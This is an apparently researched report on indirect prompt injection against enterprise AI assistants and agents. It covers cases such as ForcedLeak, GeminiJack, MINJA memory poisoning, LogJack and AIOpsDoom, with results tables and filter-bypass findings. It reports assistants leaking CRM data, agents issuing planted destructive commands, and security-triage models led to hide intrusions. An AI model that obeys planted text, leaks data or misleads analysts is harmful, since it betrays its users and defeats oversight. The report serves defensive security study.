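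In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor reported a flaw of this kind in Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack. A member of a workspace could post instructions in a public channel, even one that nobody else had joined. When a colleague asked Slack AI for a password-like key that they kept in a private channel, the assistant could retrieve both the instructions and the key, then reply with a link that had the key in its address. The key leaked only if the colleague clicked the link. According to PromptArmor, Slack at first answered that members are meant to be able to search public channels they haven't joined. This answer addressed who may read messages but not the attacker's ability to write text that Slack AI would retrieve. Slack later said that it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

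In December 2025, Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's enterprise search product. An outsider could plant text by sharing a document with an employee, or by sending an email or a calendar invitation. The product searched all these sources together, so an employee's ordinary search could retrieve the planted text. That text could make the product put other data it found into the address of an image. As with EchoLeak, the browser loaded the image without a click, which sent the data to the outsider. Google worked with Noma on a fix and changed how the product retrieves content.

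An assistant that can act on a user's behalf may leak data without any link. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw that the security company Miggo had found in Gemini, Google's assistant, and its connection to Google Calendar. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in the description field. The instructions took effect when the user asked Gemini a question such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the day's events, including the attacker's, and created a new event whose description summarised the user's private meetings. It gave the user a harmless reply. In many companies' set-ups, the attacker could read the new event.

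Google has fixed this flaw. The data left through the calendar, so filtering links out of Gemini's answers would not have stopped the leak. In the same article, the security company Praetorian warns that any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to may become a way for data to leave. Operators therefore have to consider limiting an assistant's tools as well as its links.

### Hidden text in real phishing emails

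Security researchers found all of these flaws, and none of the vendors has reported that criminals used them. Criminals could more easily use planted text to mislead the recipient, because they wouldn't need a way to get data out. KnowBe4's *Attackers Can Trick AI Assistants Into Displaying Phishing Messages* (2026) summarises a test by the security company Permiso, whose researchers sent an innocuous-looking email with barely visible instructions for Copilot. When the recipient clicked "Summarize", the summary included what looked like a security notice from Microsoft, and it could include a link. The recipient has to request the summary and then follow the link. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* says that such instructions sometimes influence the summary, which suggests that the attack is unreliable, but it doesn't give a rate.

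On 7 October 2026 the email-security company Barracuda published an analysis of a real campaign that combined the two kinds of deception. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. The message included the password, but the protection made the attachment hard for security software to inspect. Even if the recipient ignored the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox.

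One of Barracuda's sample emails appeared to be internal correspondence. Its "From" and "To" fields showed the same mailbox, it came from a public-sector domain, and a spam filter had rated it as trusted. Barracuda says attackers often hide instructions in comments in the email's code, in text that styling rules make invisible, in encoded data, or in zero-width characters. Another example was an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

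The finding shows that somebody sent such emails. Barracuda didn't say how many were sent or how many organisations received them, and Infosecurity Magazine reports no case in which an assistant repeated the planted message or a recipient lost money because of it. More than a year earlier, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had made a similar claim, that its analysts had found attacks with malicious prompts inside ordinary-looking emails, and cited a Copilot vulnerability that Microsoft had already fixed.

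Counting emails that contain hidden characters would overstate how many carry instructions to AI models. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that Microsoft searched email for a set of invisible characters that people had used to smuggle such instructions. Matches rose sharply on 9 February and stayed high on weekdays for three months. Microsoft's researchers read a sample and found no instructions to AI assistants. The senders had put the characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters looking for those words would miss them. This pattern accounted for about 96% of the flagged volume.

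Other hidden text is aimed at AI filters rather than assistants. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* reports that Sublime Security saw phishing emails padded with harmless text in a font too small to read, such as a newsletter or an entire romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that an AI spam filter would judge the email by its padding. Sublime's engineer counted a few dozen distinct cases in one week and had not seen the trick succeed. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at a handful. Darktrace sells email security and would have had little reason to understate the threat, but the count might miss victims who never noticed that their assistant had given them a slanted summary.

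### Conversations that an assistant stores

Some assistants store their conversations and retrieve them later. If an assistant can retrieve one user's conversations when answering another, everyone who can ask it a question can also write to its database.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested this on agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Each agent had a memory bank of past queries and the reasoning steps it had produced for them. When a new query q came in, the agent retrieved the k records with the most similar queries and put them in front of the model as worked examples:

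(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

where Rᵢ is the stored reasoning for query qᵢ. The model tends to imitate the examples, so a bad example can lead it to reason badly about q.

The attack, which Dong and colleagues call MINJA, uses only the ordinary query box. Suppose the attacker wants a medical agent to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks a routine question about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data has moved to B's record. The agent treats the claim as true, looks up B, and stores the question with its mistaken reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, cutting more of the false claim each time. The agent keeps making the mistake because it now retrieves its earlier mistakes as examples. The memory bank ends up containing normal-looking questions about A, each stored with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves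 these records and may answer with B's prescriptions.

Dong and colleagues tried this on three agents. One answered questions from hospital databases, one shopped in a simulated online store with products from Amazon, and one answered multiple-choice exam questions. They chose nine pairs like A and B for each combination of agent, dataset and model. For each pair, they submitted 10 or 15 attack queries, shuffled among 30 or 50 harmless ones. They then asked 10 or 30 new questions about the victim term and measured the share of responses that followed the attacker's reasoning.

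| Task | Model | Attack queries that planted a bad record | Later questions that followed the attacker's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital data, swapping patients | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital data, swapping medications | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, swapping products | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, swapping products | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, shifting the answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
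| Exam questions, shifting the answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, 98.2% of the attack queries planted a bad record, and 76.8% of the later questions produced the result the attacker wanted. Answers to unrelated questions hardly changed on the hospital and shopping tasks, so most users would not have noticed the attack. On the exam questions, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, but Dong and colleagues report that the attack also works on DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained to reason at length.

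The memory banks in these tests were small. The shopping and exam agents began with empty ones and the hospital agent with four records, so the planted records made up a large share of what each agent could retrieve. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, on three of the pairs for each task, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. They suggest this is because questions about different patients are short and similar, so harmless records crowd out the planted ones. The rate for swapping medications fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the rate for shopping with GPT-4o barely changed. A busy service could hold many thousands of records, far more than they tested, but an attacker could also submit more than 15 queries.

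Storing only successful conversations doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. The shopping agent kept a record only if the user was satisfied with the result, but in an attack, the user who judges the result is the attacker. The other two agents stored everything.

Screening the queries worked only when the screening prompt described the specific attack. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o examine each query before the agent stored it. With a prompt that described the patient-swapping trick, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack queries in the patient task but none of the 135 in the shopping task. A prompt to flag anything risky caught 123 in the patient task and 53 in the shopping task, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients.

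All of these results depend on every user's queries going into a single shared memory bank. Dong and colleagues say this is common in existing agent frameworks because an agent needs many examples from many users to perform well. They also cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, but this is a poor example because it lets OpenAI use conversations for training and does not make one user's saved memories retrievable by another. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that if each user has a separate memory bank, an attacker has to take over the victim's account first.

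Only support staff can use Velmarsh's assistant, so even with a shared memory bank, an attacker would have to be an employee or have an employee's password. If the company later offered the same assistant to customers through a chat window on its website, and the assistant learned from every conversation, any visitor could add to the examples it uses to answer staff.

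## How does outsiders' text end up in customer records and internal logs?

Anyone with a browser can write to Velmarsh's customer records through the shop's contact form, and to its server logs by sending requests to the web server. Both look like the company's own data because only staff can open them.

### What customers write in their own records

Most companies keep customer records in customer relationship management (CRM) software, such as Salesforce. Employees fill in some fields, and software fills in others, such as the date of an order. Customers and strangers write much of the free text. The table shows typical arrangements at an online shop.

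| Free-text field | What the writer needs | Where the text goes |
|---|---|---|
| Contact or sales-enquiry form | Nothing | A new record, or an existing one if the email address matches |
| Support ticket | An email address, or sometimes an account | The ticket, alongside the replies from staff |
| Product review | A free account, and on some sites a purchase | The product's page, and often the reviewer's record |
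| Order note, such as delivery instructions | An order, which the buyer can usually cancel | The order |
| Name, company and postal address | Nothing, or a free account | Most records about that customer |

An employee who opens a record in the CRM can usually tell a customer's message from a colleague's note because they appear in separate, labelled boxes. A connector that converts the record to plain text may lose those labels. One chunk could then contain a customer's false claim that Velmarsh had promised a refund, followed by a note from the support team, with nothing to show that different people wrote them. The false claim can then mislead the assistant.

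### ForcedLeak

ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, that could have allowed an outsider to steal CRM data by filling in a web form. Noma Security reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). It affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature for publishing web forms. Each submission becomes a lead, the record of a possible customer. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of people who fill in these forms.

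*ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker put instructions in the form's Description field, which accepts 42,000 characters. Salesforce saved the submission as an ordinary lead. When an employee later asked Agentforce to deal with the lead, Agentforce read the record and carried out the planted instructions along with the employee's request. It looked up sensitive CRM data and sent it out in a web address on a domain the attacker controlled.

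Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the last step, but one domain on its list of permitted sites had expired, and anyone could register it for about $5. Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in lists of image addresses.

The attacker had to guess less than in EchoLeak, where the planted email had to match the employee's question. A sales team eventually looks at every new lead, and when someone asks the agent about the planted lead, the agent reads the attacker's text.

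The flaw's severity score was first 9.1 out of 10 and later 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, reports that Noma said companies whose agents regularly process leads from outside might have been affected. Noma was describing who might have been exposed, which isn't evidence that anyone stole data.

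Salesforce fixed the flaw by securing the expired domain again and enforcing a list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Enforcement began on 8 September 2025, TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports, and administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed to the list. Salesforce takes a similar approach in its newer Agentforce Coworker, which removes web addresses from its output by default. The instructions in Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* give all of Google Docs as an example of an address to trust. Outsiders can publish on Google Docs too, so this entry would also allow pages the company didn't create.

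These measures restrict where data can go, but outsiders can still write in the Description field. Any instructions submitted before September 2025 would still be in the CRM. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) therefore advised companies to review their existing lead records.

In April 2026 another security company, Capsule Security, also used a public lead form to attack Agentforce. When an employee asked the agent to review a lead, the agent followed the instructions inside it. A report on longform.social calls this flaw PipeLeak. Capsule also found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which Microsoft scored at 7.5 for severity and fixed on its own servers. It found that data left Copilot Studio even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour as suspicious. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026)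 says that both Microsoft and Salesforce issued patches, but an AI system wrote that summary, so it's weak evidence of what Salesforce changed.

### Support tickets

Anyone who asks for help can write a support ticket, and an assistant has to read the ticket to help. On 25 August 2025, Salesforce announced that Agentforce would ask for human confirmation before it creates or comments on a case (Salesforce's term for a ticket), cancels an order or resets a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* gives prompt injection as the reason. Salesforce had made the same change for updates to customers' contact details eleven days earlier.

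The advisories describe a precaution and don't report an attack, but they show that Salesforce considered planted text a risk to routine support work. If an agent follows an attacker's instructions in one ticket and adds a comment to another, the second ticket contains the attacker's text under the agent's name. Requiring an employee to confirm the comment gives them a chance to stop this. Confirmation helps less when the attacker is the one chatting with the agent, because the attacker would agree.

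A ticket can also start an automated repair. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium 2026) studies agents that diagnose and fix faults in computer systems, some of which start work when a user files a ticket. An attacker could report that a page has stopped loading, and would then control both when the agent starts and what it reads first. The paper describes this as close to ideal for an attacker, but its experiments used automatic alerts and a fixed schedule to start the agents, so it gives no success rate for tickets.

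### What servers copy into their logs

A log is a record that software keeps of its own activity. Engineers use logs to find out why something failed, and they often need to know exactly what the visitor sent. Programs therefore copy parts of the visitor's request into the log, especially when the request causes an error.

| Part of a log entry | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Time and result of the request | The server |
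| Visitor's network address | The network; a visitor can change it but can't put a sentence in it |
| Address of the page requested | The visitor, even if no such page exists |
| Referrer, the page the visitor supposedly came from | The visitor's software, which can send any text |
| User agent, the browser's name and version | The visitor's software, which can send any text |
| Username in a failed login | The visitor |
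| Input quoted in an error message | The visitor |

Pasquini and colleagues used a small social network as a test application to show how outsiders' text reaches a log. When they requested a page that didn't exist, the server wrote the made-up address into the log twice, together with the referrer. When they tried to follow a user who didn't exist, the program logged a warning that included the invented username. Neither request required special access to the log.

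Cloud storage logs also contain text chosen by outsiders. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that attackers choose the names of the files they create or request, and that cloud providers record those names exactly. They think providers are right to do so, but recommend separating the fields the provider sets from those the visitor supplies. Software would then limit the length of the visitor's text, neutralise its special characters and mark it as data before a model reads it.

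Manivannan and Alharthi built an agent that investigates intrusions by monitoring a decoy, a storage area that honest users have no reason to open. If the decoy accepts new files, attackers can easily leave text there for the agent to read. The prototype groups events using only fields from the provider but does not yet include the other protections.

### The Gemini Cloud Assist flaw

Google Cloud customers can ask an assistant called Gemini Cloud Assist to explain their logs. Tenable, a security company, found that the assistant was reading the raw log entries, including text from visitors (*The Trifecta*, 2025).

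Tenable set up a mock victim running a small program on Google Cloud. It sent the program a request with instructions in the user-agent field, which Google's logging service recorded. Some of the characters made the log entry appear to end early, so a model reading it would treat what followed as something other than log data. When the mock victim asked an AI assistant to explain the entry, the summary included a phishing link. The assistant hid most of the underlying text unless the user expanded it, so the user would see the link but not where it came from.

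The victim didn't have to select the attacker's entry, because a general question, such as why an app was failing for some users, could also cause the assistant to look through the logs. Tenable listed ten kinds of Google Cloud service through which an outsider could plant text without logging in, and noted that an attacker could target many companies at once. It also said that planted text should be able to make the assistant look up a company's cloud resources and put the results in a link, but its demonstration showed only the phishing link.

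Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the flaw as medium risk. Tenable reported it on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it was fixed. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* also reports the fix. Log summaries now show link addresses as text instead of clickable links, so users can see where they lead. The change Tenable describes affects only the output, so a visitor's text could still make a summary wrong.

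### Hiding an intrusion from a security assistant

Companies employ security analysts to watch logs for signs of an attack, and some now give the analysts an AI assistant that sorts and summarises the entries. An attacker who knows this can use one request both to try to break in and to plant text that makes the assistant overlook the attempt.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. For each test, they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing, and planted text in one field of each of those 120. The model had to label an entry as harmless or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response. They counted the planted text as successful if the model labelled the entry harmless, left out or played down the intrusion in its summary, or recommended doing nothing.

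The planted text took four forms: a direct order to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim to come from the security team, a fake end to the log followed by a verdict, and an order that looked like encoded data. Testing each form with four defences and three tasks made 48 combinations. The table gives the results for the most successful attack on labelling and on summaries, and the average across all attacks and tasks.

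| Defence | False authority, labelling | Imitated end of log, summaries | Average of all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Fields in tags, with a warning that they are untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| The same, plus a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Tags and warning, plus a fixed set of permitted outputs | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages understate how well the attacks would work in practice, because half of the combinations used kinds of text that rarely or never worked. Blunt orders never changed a label, though they affected up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Text that looked like encoded data never worked, but it was ordinary text with a prefix, so its failure is weak evidence about how real encoding would perform. An attacker would choose one of the other two kinds, for which the average falls from about 51% without defences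 to 24% with the fixed outputs.

The fixed set of outputs had the lowest average, but it let through more false claims of authority in the labelling task than the tags alone did. Pandey and Bhujang suggest this is because the defence restricts the answer only after the model has read the claim. The model can still choose the wrong label from the permitted list.

Summaries were harder to protect than labels, since a summary can mislead an analyst just by leaving something out. In the test where 96% of attacks succeeded, Pandey and Bhujang used an automatic count and found no summaries that explicitly called the entry harmless. But the one summary they quote from this type of attack calls the entry benign, so the count may have missed some.

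The study also included a program that predicted the model's behaviour from earlier research. It predicted that blunt orders would work on 92% of the entries in the labelling task without defences, but they worked on none. This is a reason not to rely on older results about such orders, and also to be cautious about this study, which used a single model and artificial logs.

### Getting an agent to run planted commands

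An assistant that can repair systems could do more damage than one that only writes summaries. In *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), an independent researcher tested eight models as debugging agents for Amazon's cloud. Each agent could read logs and other records and issue commands, but the test software intercepted the commands so that none ran.

Shah wrote 32 records with planted commands and 10 harmless ones for comparison. Some of the commands would have given the attacker more access or leaked data, and six would have run the attacker's own code. Shah gave each model each record five times under three sets of instructions. One set permitted fixes, one strongly encouraged them, and one required the agent to report its findings without fixing anything.

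| Model | Issued the planted command, fixes permitted | Issued the planted command, told only to report | Issued a dangerous command after a harmless record, fixes permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
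| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns count only trials in which the agent's first dangerous command exactly copied the planted one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the trials with planted text. It issued none after reading harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of the trials with planted text and 18% of those without, so there is no similar evidence that the planted text influenced it.

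Detecting an attack didn't always prevent harm. Sonnet detected the planted text in 72% of trials, but in some of those it still issued a dangerous command. In one case Gemini removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

Six of the eight models issued commands that would have run the attacker's code, while the two Claude models never did. Telling an agent only to report removed most of the danger, but it also stops the agent from fixing anything. Shah notes that an agent with read-only tools could not have run any of the planted commands.

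Shah wrote all 32 records by hand and classified commands with simple text patterns, which can miss or misclassify some. The published error margins treat the 160 trials per model as independent, but the trials repeat the same 32 records, so the true uncertainty is larger. The agents could also issue any command, so Shah considers the results an upper limit for more restricted agents.

Pasquini and colleagues attacked from outside, through the public part of each application. Their tool, AIOpsDoom, first lists the pages and forms that a visitor can reach. It then sends faulty requests with the planted text in every field it can change, including the names of pages that don't exist. Some of the resulting errors put the text in the logs. More than 100 failed requests in a minute also set off an alert, which started the repair agent. The attacker could therefore plant the text and activate the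 agent with the same requests.

The planted text gave a false explanation for these errors and a harmful fix. In the test on the social network, it attributed the errors to an outdated web server and recommended an upgrade from a software source that would belong to the attacker in a real attack. The agent repeated this advice and added the server's exact version number, which it had looked up. This detail could make the recommendation more convincing to an engineer who has to approve it.

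The experiment consisted of 180 runs, five for each combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful fixes. The agent proposed or carried out the attacker's fix in 90% of runs overall, 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Of the three applications, a hotel-booking one had the lowest rate, 82%, because it recorded only the web addresses of requests, and the encoding used in those addresses garbled the text. When the agent ran on a schedule with no alert, the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs.

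A second model judged whether the agent's proposal matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked its judgments on 20 runs. The applications had no faults of their own during the attacks, so the agent had only the attacker's errors to explain. In a real failure, the agent would have to weigh the planted explanation against evidence of the true cause.

Text that sounded like routine maintenance worked better than undisguised commands in these experiments too. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard prompt injections on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs. Shah found that GPT-4o resisted an obvious planted command in all five trials. It issued a disguised command, which referred to an invented company procedure, in all five.

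### Why filters missed the planted text

Shah ran the 32 records through three filters meant to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's caught one, Google's caught none, and an open-source filter from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter has no score because it doesn't inspect the results that an agent's tools return. The filters did detect the same planted text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. When Shah reported the gap in Google's filter, Google replied that its reward programme didn't cover such bypasses.

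Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with AIOpsDoom. Microsoft's filter and one from Meta missed every planted text, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm. Logs often contain error messages and repair advice, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrasing has little basis for distinguishing a planted fix from a real one.

### How the text reached the models

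None of these experiments used a vector index. The agents in LogJack and in the AIOpsDoom tests read their sources live through tools, as Gemini Cloud Assist does. Pandey and Bhujang put each log entry directly into the prompt. The planted text therefore never had to outscore other chunks to reach the model, so the success rates are more relevant to Velmarsh's logs, which the assistant searches live, than to a log index.

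An agent that reads records live can still miss the planted text. In the AIOpsDoom tests, the attack worked 97% of the time on a social network and 92% of the time on an online shop, which produced many more records that visitors couldn't influence. Agents often read only the most recent entries, so AIOpsDoom sends its requests in random order to make those entries more likely to include some from each kind of request.

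Velmarsh copies its customer records into an index every night, so text planted in a record would have to match an employee's question to be retrieved. A long field makes a match easier. At about four characters per token, 42,000 characters would fill around 25 chunks with OpenAI's default settings, and an attacker could write each chunk on a different subject, as Aim Labs did with its email to Copilot.

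### Removing strangers' text from logs

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes visitors' text from logs before the agent reads them. It relies on programs writing most of their log entries in a fixed format.

Before deploying the agent, the operator runs the same crawler and request tool that AIOpsDoom uses, but with a harmless marker word as the text. Visitors can write to any part of the logs where the marker appears. A language model drafts a template for each type of log entry that separates the visitor's text from the rest. When the agent requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the visitor's text with a label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Human engineers can still read the original log.

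AIOpsShield needed 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the shop. With the templates in place, none of the AIOpsDoom attacks succeeded. This was partly expected, because the defence used the attacker's own tool to find the places to protect. A different attacker might find an entry point that the tool missed, and some programs write messages too irregular for a template. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that operators add entry points they know about and check the templates by hand.

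They also tested whether the agent could still do its job. Across 12 repair tasks, it succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. The agent failed every run of five tasks with or without the defence, so only the other seven could have shown any loss.

The defence is probably less suited to a security analyst's assistant, which may need the exact text of a request to recognise an attack. It's even less suited to customer records. An engineer can usually find a broken server without knowing what a visitor typed, but Velmarsh's support staff can't answer a complaint that the assistant has replaced with a label.

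## Is an internal database safer than an external one?

An internal database is harder to attack than a collection of public pages because outsiders usually can't see what it contains or question the assistant that searches it. But outsiders can still write to many internal databases, and the documents stored alongside their text are more valuable than public pages. The table compares a typical staff assistant, which searches a company's own systems, with a typical public assistant, which searches public pages.

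| Property | Internal database | External database |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write? | Employees and invited guests, and often strangers through email, forms and logs | Site owners, and on many sites anyone with a free account |
| Do records identify the author? | Yes for employees, often not for people writing from outside | Usually only by a username |
| Can the attacker see competing documents? | An outsider can't; an employee can see some | Yes, nearly all of them |
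| Can the attacker query the system and observe the effect? | An outsider can't; an employee can | Yes |
| How predictable are the queries? | Staff repeat routine questions, but an outsider has to guess the subjects | Consumers' questions are easy to guess |
| How fast do edits take effect? | Between a few seconds and about a day | At the next crawl, or at once with a live search |
| What confidential text lies beside the planted text? | Contracts, customer details, private messages | Little or none |
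| Who can remove the text? | The company | The site's owner or moderators; the company can only drop it from its own index |

Whether an attacker can query the system depends on who is allowed to use the assistant, not on where its texts come from. Velmarsh's assistant searches a public repair forum, but forum members can't query it because only support staff have access. Another company might let the public query a chatbot that searches internal documents.

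### Why an outsider finds an internal database harder to attack

Most people who can add files to a company's shared drive have company-issued accounts. An employee who adds a false document can be identified and risks dismissal, while a forum member who posts one risks only a ban. The company can also delete a harmful document as soon as someone finds it, without having to persuade a forum moderator.

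An outsider also gets little feedback. In one of Shafran and colleagues' jamming methods, software improved the planted document one token at a time. In each of up to 1,000 rounds, it tried 32 changes, queried the system after each one, and kept the version whose answer came closest to a refusal. A stranger who emails Velmarsh can't do this because they never see an answer. Even an employee couldn't do it if the index updates only once a night, because the full 32,000 trials, at one per night, would take more than 80 years.

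The same experiments assumed that the attacker knows the exact query. Shafran and colleagues consider this common, because companies use RAG to fill in standard questionnaires or build fixed phrasings into their software. An outsider may not know those phrasings, but a planted document can often be retrieved without an exact match. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, added documents to three medical collections, the largest holding about 2 million abstracts. Each planted document began with the question it targeted. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the planted document was still among the top two results about 80% of the time in most cases tested.

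An attacker therefore needs to guess what staff will ask about, but not their exact words. In the main test, rates were consistently higher for the set with the longest questions, so an employee's short question may match a planted document less well.

Re-indexing speed varies more between feeds than between internal and external databases. Microsoft says Copilot indexes a user's mailbox in near real time, new files on shared SharePoint sites daily, and edits to files already in the index immediately. Practical 365's *Extending SharePoint Enterprise Search with Microsoft Graph Connectors* reports that content arriving through connectors can take up to a day to update.

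### What planted text gains from an internal location

Strangers who can't open an internal database can often write to it through the support mailbox, the contact form or the fields that servers copy into logs. Text can also enter through a wiki that hundreds of employees can edit. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) considers an assistant that helps engineers repair computer systems by retrieving runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for handling faults. An attacker could edit the wiki the runbooks come from, or write in a ticket that the system later indexes, without access to the machine that runs the model.

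The index itself offers no protection. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that FAISS, a widely used software library for searching embeddings, does not track who owns a document or who may write one. The surrounding software has to enforce any such rules, and they do not stop an attacker who has legitimate write access.

Text may also seem more credible because the company stores it in an internal system. Microsoft's search labels each connected item with its source, for example as a page from the company's wiki. The label shows which system stored the text, even if a customer wrote it. *TriFleetRCA* describes an engineer who follows a corrupted runbook at three in the morning and issues a destructive command. This argument is plausible, but neither source measured whether employees trust an answer more when it comes from an internal system.

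The argument about confidential data has stronger support. EchoLeak was worth attempting because Copilot searched an employee's email together with the company's private files. An assistant that only searched forum posts would have little to leak beyond the user's own questions. Attackers who want to steal data therefore have more reason to target an internal database, while those who only want to spread a false claim will usually find a public page easier.

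### Read permission and authorship

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, calls access control the most fundamental line of defence in RAG. Usually, the operator gives each role permission to read or write particular documents, and the system blocks anyone without it. This stops a stranger from uploading a file to Velmarsh's shared drive, but not from sending the company an email, because the company wants its mail server to accept messages from strangers.

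Most work on access control for company assistants is about preventing leaks. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes a strict rule. If Alice uses an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, the draft should contain only material that Bob is also allowed to read. This rule covers everyone who receives the answer, but it doesn't limit who can write to the database.

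The gap is easy to see in symbols. Let readers(d) be the set of people who may open text d. When employee u asks a question, the system applies top-k retrieval to a reduced database:

D(u) = { d in D : u is in readers(d) }

The author of d appears neither in this condition nor in the similarity score that ranks the remaining texts.

Suppose Velmarsh's battery warranty covers only the first owner. Someone who bought a used bicycle wants a free battery, so they write in the contact form that Velmarsh's warranty team has confirmed that the warranty transfers to the second owner. The message goes into a customer record that support staff may read but couriers may not. That night, the connector copies the record and the correct list of its permitted readers into the index.

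A week later, Priya, a support employee, asks the assistant whether second owners get free batteries. She is on the list, so the system includes the record in her search. The assistant retrieves it because the message closely matches her question, and shows the answer only to her. Every read permission works as intended, but the model's context still contains a false statement about Velmarsh's policy from a person who would benefit from it.

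Correct permissions can even make a wrong answer more likely. If Velmarsh keeps its warranty terms in a folder that only managters can open, the system leaves those terms out of Priya's search, so it can retrieve the false message but not the document that contradicts it. Restricting the customer record to fewer employees would improve privacy, but anyone who still had access could get the same wrong answer.

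### ConfusedPilot and dishonest employees

Unlike an outsider, an employee can open many of the competing documents, knows what colleagues ask, and can check the assistant's answers. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a bad employee might want to stop an assistant from answering questions about customer complaints.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested what an employee could do to Microsoft 365 Copilot by sharing a file. The researchers worked at the University of Texas at Austin and the data-security company Symmetry Systems. The name refers to the "confused deputy", a long-standing computer security problem in which someone with few privileges tricks a program with more privileges into misusing them.

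Researchers invented a company with three employees. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes an accurate report that sales of a fleece jacket are rising. Eve, who works under her, writes a false report that they are falling. Bob, an executive, asks Copilot about the sales before deciding whether to expand in the region. Both reports are in SharePoint, and all three employees can open them.

The false report did little damage by itself. Copilot described both reports and linked to each, so Bob would have noticed the contradiction. But when RoyChowdhury and colleagues added a sentence to Eve's report claiming that it overrode all other documents, Copilot answered only from the false report and didn't mention Alice's. The sentence had this effect whether it was at the beginning, middle or end of the report.

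Other added sentences caused different failures. One was an instruction not to cite the report, supposedly for privacy, and Copilot left the link to Eve's file out of its answer. Another described the report as confidential, and Copilot refused to answer the question, even though Alice's report was still available and unrestricted.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also repeated the same query until the response changed, to measure how long a new file took to affect the answers. They filled the drive with documents made from HotpotQA, a public set of questions and reference texts.

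| Effect of the planted text | 100 genuine documents, 1 malicious | 500 genuine documents, 50 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot ignores the genuine documents | 74 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Copilot omits the citation | 213 seconds | 687 seconds |
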